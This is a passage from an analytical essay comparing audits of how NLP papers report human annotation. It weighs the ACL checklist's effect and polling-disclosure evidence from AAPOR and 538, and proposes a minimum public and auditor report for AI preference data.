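Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from ACL venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 26 fields about each annotation task from the full text of 1,995 papers, which yielded data on 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. Mei and colleagues had people code 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which human evaluators judged longer generated texts. They used 20 criteria and gave a paper credit for a criterion if it reported any relevant information.

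| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, share of tasks | Mei and colleagues, share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 34.1% | 51.8% |
| Recruitment | 90.4% (type of person) | 35.1% (platform) |
| Training | 18.7% | No separate figure |
| Handling of disagreement | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| Filtering | 25.1% | 5.7% |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between the audits. For recruitment, Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted any paper that identified the type of person who did the work, so "crowdworkers" was enough, while Mei and colleagues looked for the platform. For guidelines, Kunilovskaya and colleagues were stricter, looking for a document that would let another team repeat the task. Their figure for disagreement is also a little low because it includes tasks with only one annotator, which have no disagreement to resolve.

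The low figures for filtering are ambiguous. If a paper mentions no filtering, the researchers may have kept everything or failed to report what they removed. Readers could tell which if papers followed AAPOR's requirement to state when no checks took place.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested Gemini by comparing its answers with human coding of 72 tasks from 41 other papers. At least two people had coded each paper and then settled their disagreements. Gemini matched the final answers 79.9% of the time, and two people matched each other 79.2% of the time before discussion. Both levels of agreement were moderate after correcting for chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 and 0.59).

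Agreement was weaker on two of the details that matter most here. Gemini matched the human answers on 71.9% of tasks for guidelines (alpha 0.43) and 59.4% for recruitment (alpha 0.38). The overall recruitment rate may still be fairly accurate, because confusing "crowdworkers" with "mixed group" counts as an error in the test but doesn't change whether the paper named a group. The guidelines rate may be too high because Gemini was told to accept broken links, while the human coders were told to require working ones. The researchers also dropped 20 papers from the test set, usually because they had too many tasks or the tasks were too hard to separate, so Gemini may have made more mistakes on complicated papers in the main set.

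Mei and colleagues used human coders for these figures, but the coders also agreed only moderately. In a test on only five papers, they matched the lead researchers' answers to yes/no questions 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Still, coding errors don't easily explain the broad result, since half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details and none reported all of them.

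### The effect of the ACL checklist

ACL introduced its checklist in 2022. To look for an effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score, the share of applicable details that the paper reported, and fitted this equation:

score = a + b × year + c × after + d × (year × after)

The variable "after" is 0 through 2021 and 1 from 2022 onward. With years counted from 2022, b is the trend before the checklist, c is any jump when it was introduced, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. They found a modest rise in 2022 and slower improvement afterwards, with no evidence of a substantial jump.

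The overall score hides large changes in individual details. The last column shows whether the ACL checklist has a question about each one.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | On the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | Yes |
| Type of person recruited | 86.9% | 91.7% | Yes |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | No |
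| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | No |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Filtering | 28.1% | 23.9% | No |

The release of guidelines nearly doubled, as one would expect if the checklist worked, and reporting of filtering, which isn't on the checklist, fell. But reporting of training and the number of annotators also rose, though neither is on the checklist. Reporting was already improving before 2022, so comparing averages for two four-year periods can't separate the checklist's effect from the existing trend.

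The equation accounts for that trend but can't establish cause either. It has no comparison group of similar papers submitted without a required checklist. ACL based its checklist on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their reporting habits before ACL adopted its own. ACL conferences also adopted the checklist on different dates and were changing their reviewing system around the same time. Papers that used people to evaluate models became more common after 2022, and these papers tend to report less. That shift can't explain the whole slowdown, since reporting leveled off both in those papers and in papers that created datasets.

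The checklist may have helped, particularly with guidelines, but a requirement that nobody enforces is evidently not enough, since most tasks in the later period still came without usable guidelines.

### Disclosure and the accuracy of polls

Better reporting helps readers judge data but doesn't necessarily improve the data. Polling offers a rare test because election results show how accurate the polls were. In *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024), the polling analysis site 538 compared other pollsters with those that, as of December 2023, belonged to AAPOR's Transparency Initiative or shared data with the Roper Center, a polling archive. The members and data sharers were over 3.5 points more accurate than the others in 2000. Their advantage had shrunk to about 1.8 points by 2022 but was still statistically significant.

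Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an earlier analysis by Nate Silver, who rates pollsters, as a sign that willingness to disclose is a proxy for quality. That interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that disclosure *causes* quality. The Initiative began in 2014, so membership can't explain an advantage that members had in 2000. Some pollsters may already have been sharing data with Roper, but it is more likely that better firms chose to join later. The 2023 members with records from 2000 had also stayed in business for more than two decades, and less accurate firms may not have lasted that long.

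Resources could explain part of the advantage too. AAPOR (2025), a task force report on the 2024 US election, found that firms that released many polls were slightly more accurate. Such firms may also find it easier to document their work. The report also found that most major choices of method had little relationship with accuracy. A more convincing test of the Initiative would follow the same firms before and after they joined, alongside similar firms that never did.

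Willingness to disclose is probably a weaker sign of quality among AI labs than among pollsters. A lab with unusually good instructions has more to lose by publishing them, so withholding them may not mean that its data is poor. Readers also can't check preference data against an election result, as they can with polls. The better argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders find mistakes, as Argilla did in UltraFeedback, even if it doesn't make developers more careful.

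### A minimum report for preference data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend releasing the instructions with their examples and test questions, the prompt wording, and information about the labelers. The table below adds the details that readers need, based on earlier sections. It is meant for cases where the preference data stays private. Developers of public datasets can often also release much of what is in the last column, as OpenAI did with the anonymous labeler codes in its summary data.

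| Item | Safe to publish | For an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the judgments are for; whom the labelers should represent | Nothing more |
| Dates | When collection began and ended | Nothing more |
| Recruitment | Type of supplier, countries, languages, entry requirements, pay range | Vendors' names; entry test questions |
| Labelers | Number; broad background groups; share of judgments from the busiest tenth | Individual characteristics |
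| Prompts and answers | Sources, topics, types of model, rule for pairing answers | Private prompts; names of unreleased models |
| Instructions and screen | Final instructions, answer scale, screenshot, dates of major changes | Earlier versions; any withheld passages |
| Nonresponse | People invited, rejected and lost; comparisons shown and skipped | Counts for each labeler |
| Agreement | Judgments per item; vote splits; results of repeated items | Each labeler's judgments |
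| Aggregation | Exact rule, including the treatment of ties | Code |
| Filtering | Rules in order; numbers removed by reason and topic | Discarded comparisons; details of fraud checks |
| Conversion | Formula that turns ratings into training pairs | Code |
| AI's role | Share of AI feedback; judge model and version; human checks | The judge's prompt, if secret |

Developers should complete every line, even if the answer is "none" or "unknown". AAPOR's 2021 guidance lets pollsters describe proprietary methods in general terms, such as "a proprietary formula based on several questions". A description that general would be too vague for aggregation or filtering, where the exact rule matters.

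Instructions are the hardest item because the previous section ranked them most important and they are also among the most valuable to a competitor. A lab could wait until collection ends and publish the final version with a few passages removed. The auditor would read the whole document and report publicly whether the missing passages affect the lab's claims. For example, if a lab reported that its model had become less likely to refuse medical questions, readers would need to know whether a withheld passage told labelers to penalize refusals.

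To protect labelers' privacy, the developer should publish each background characteristic separately and merge small groups. Under AAPOR's 2026 code, researchers should also consider whether someone could use AI tools to identify participants from the released information. Labelers' prompts and free-text explanations are a particular risk, because people may mention their jobs, families or health.

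An auditor should also check the report against the records. They could rerun the aggregation rule on the individual votes, confirm that the counts of removed comparisons add up, and read a random sample of the discarded ones. If the auditor published only a certificate, readers would still lack the facts they need to interpret a result, so the public column has to include those facts.

The public part can be short. Mei and colleagues describe most of the essential details of their own coding in one paragraph, including who the coders were, how they trained and how often they agreed. Most of the remaining work is keeping records during collection, when the numbers are still easy to get.
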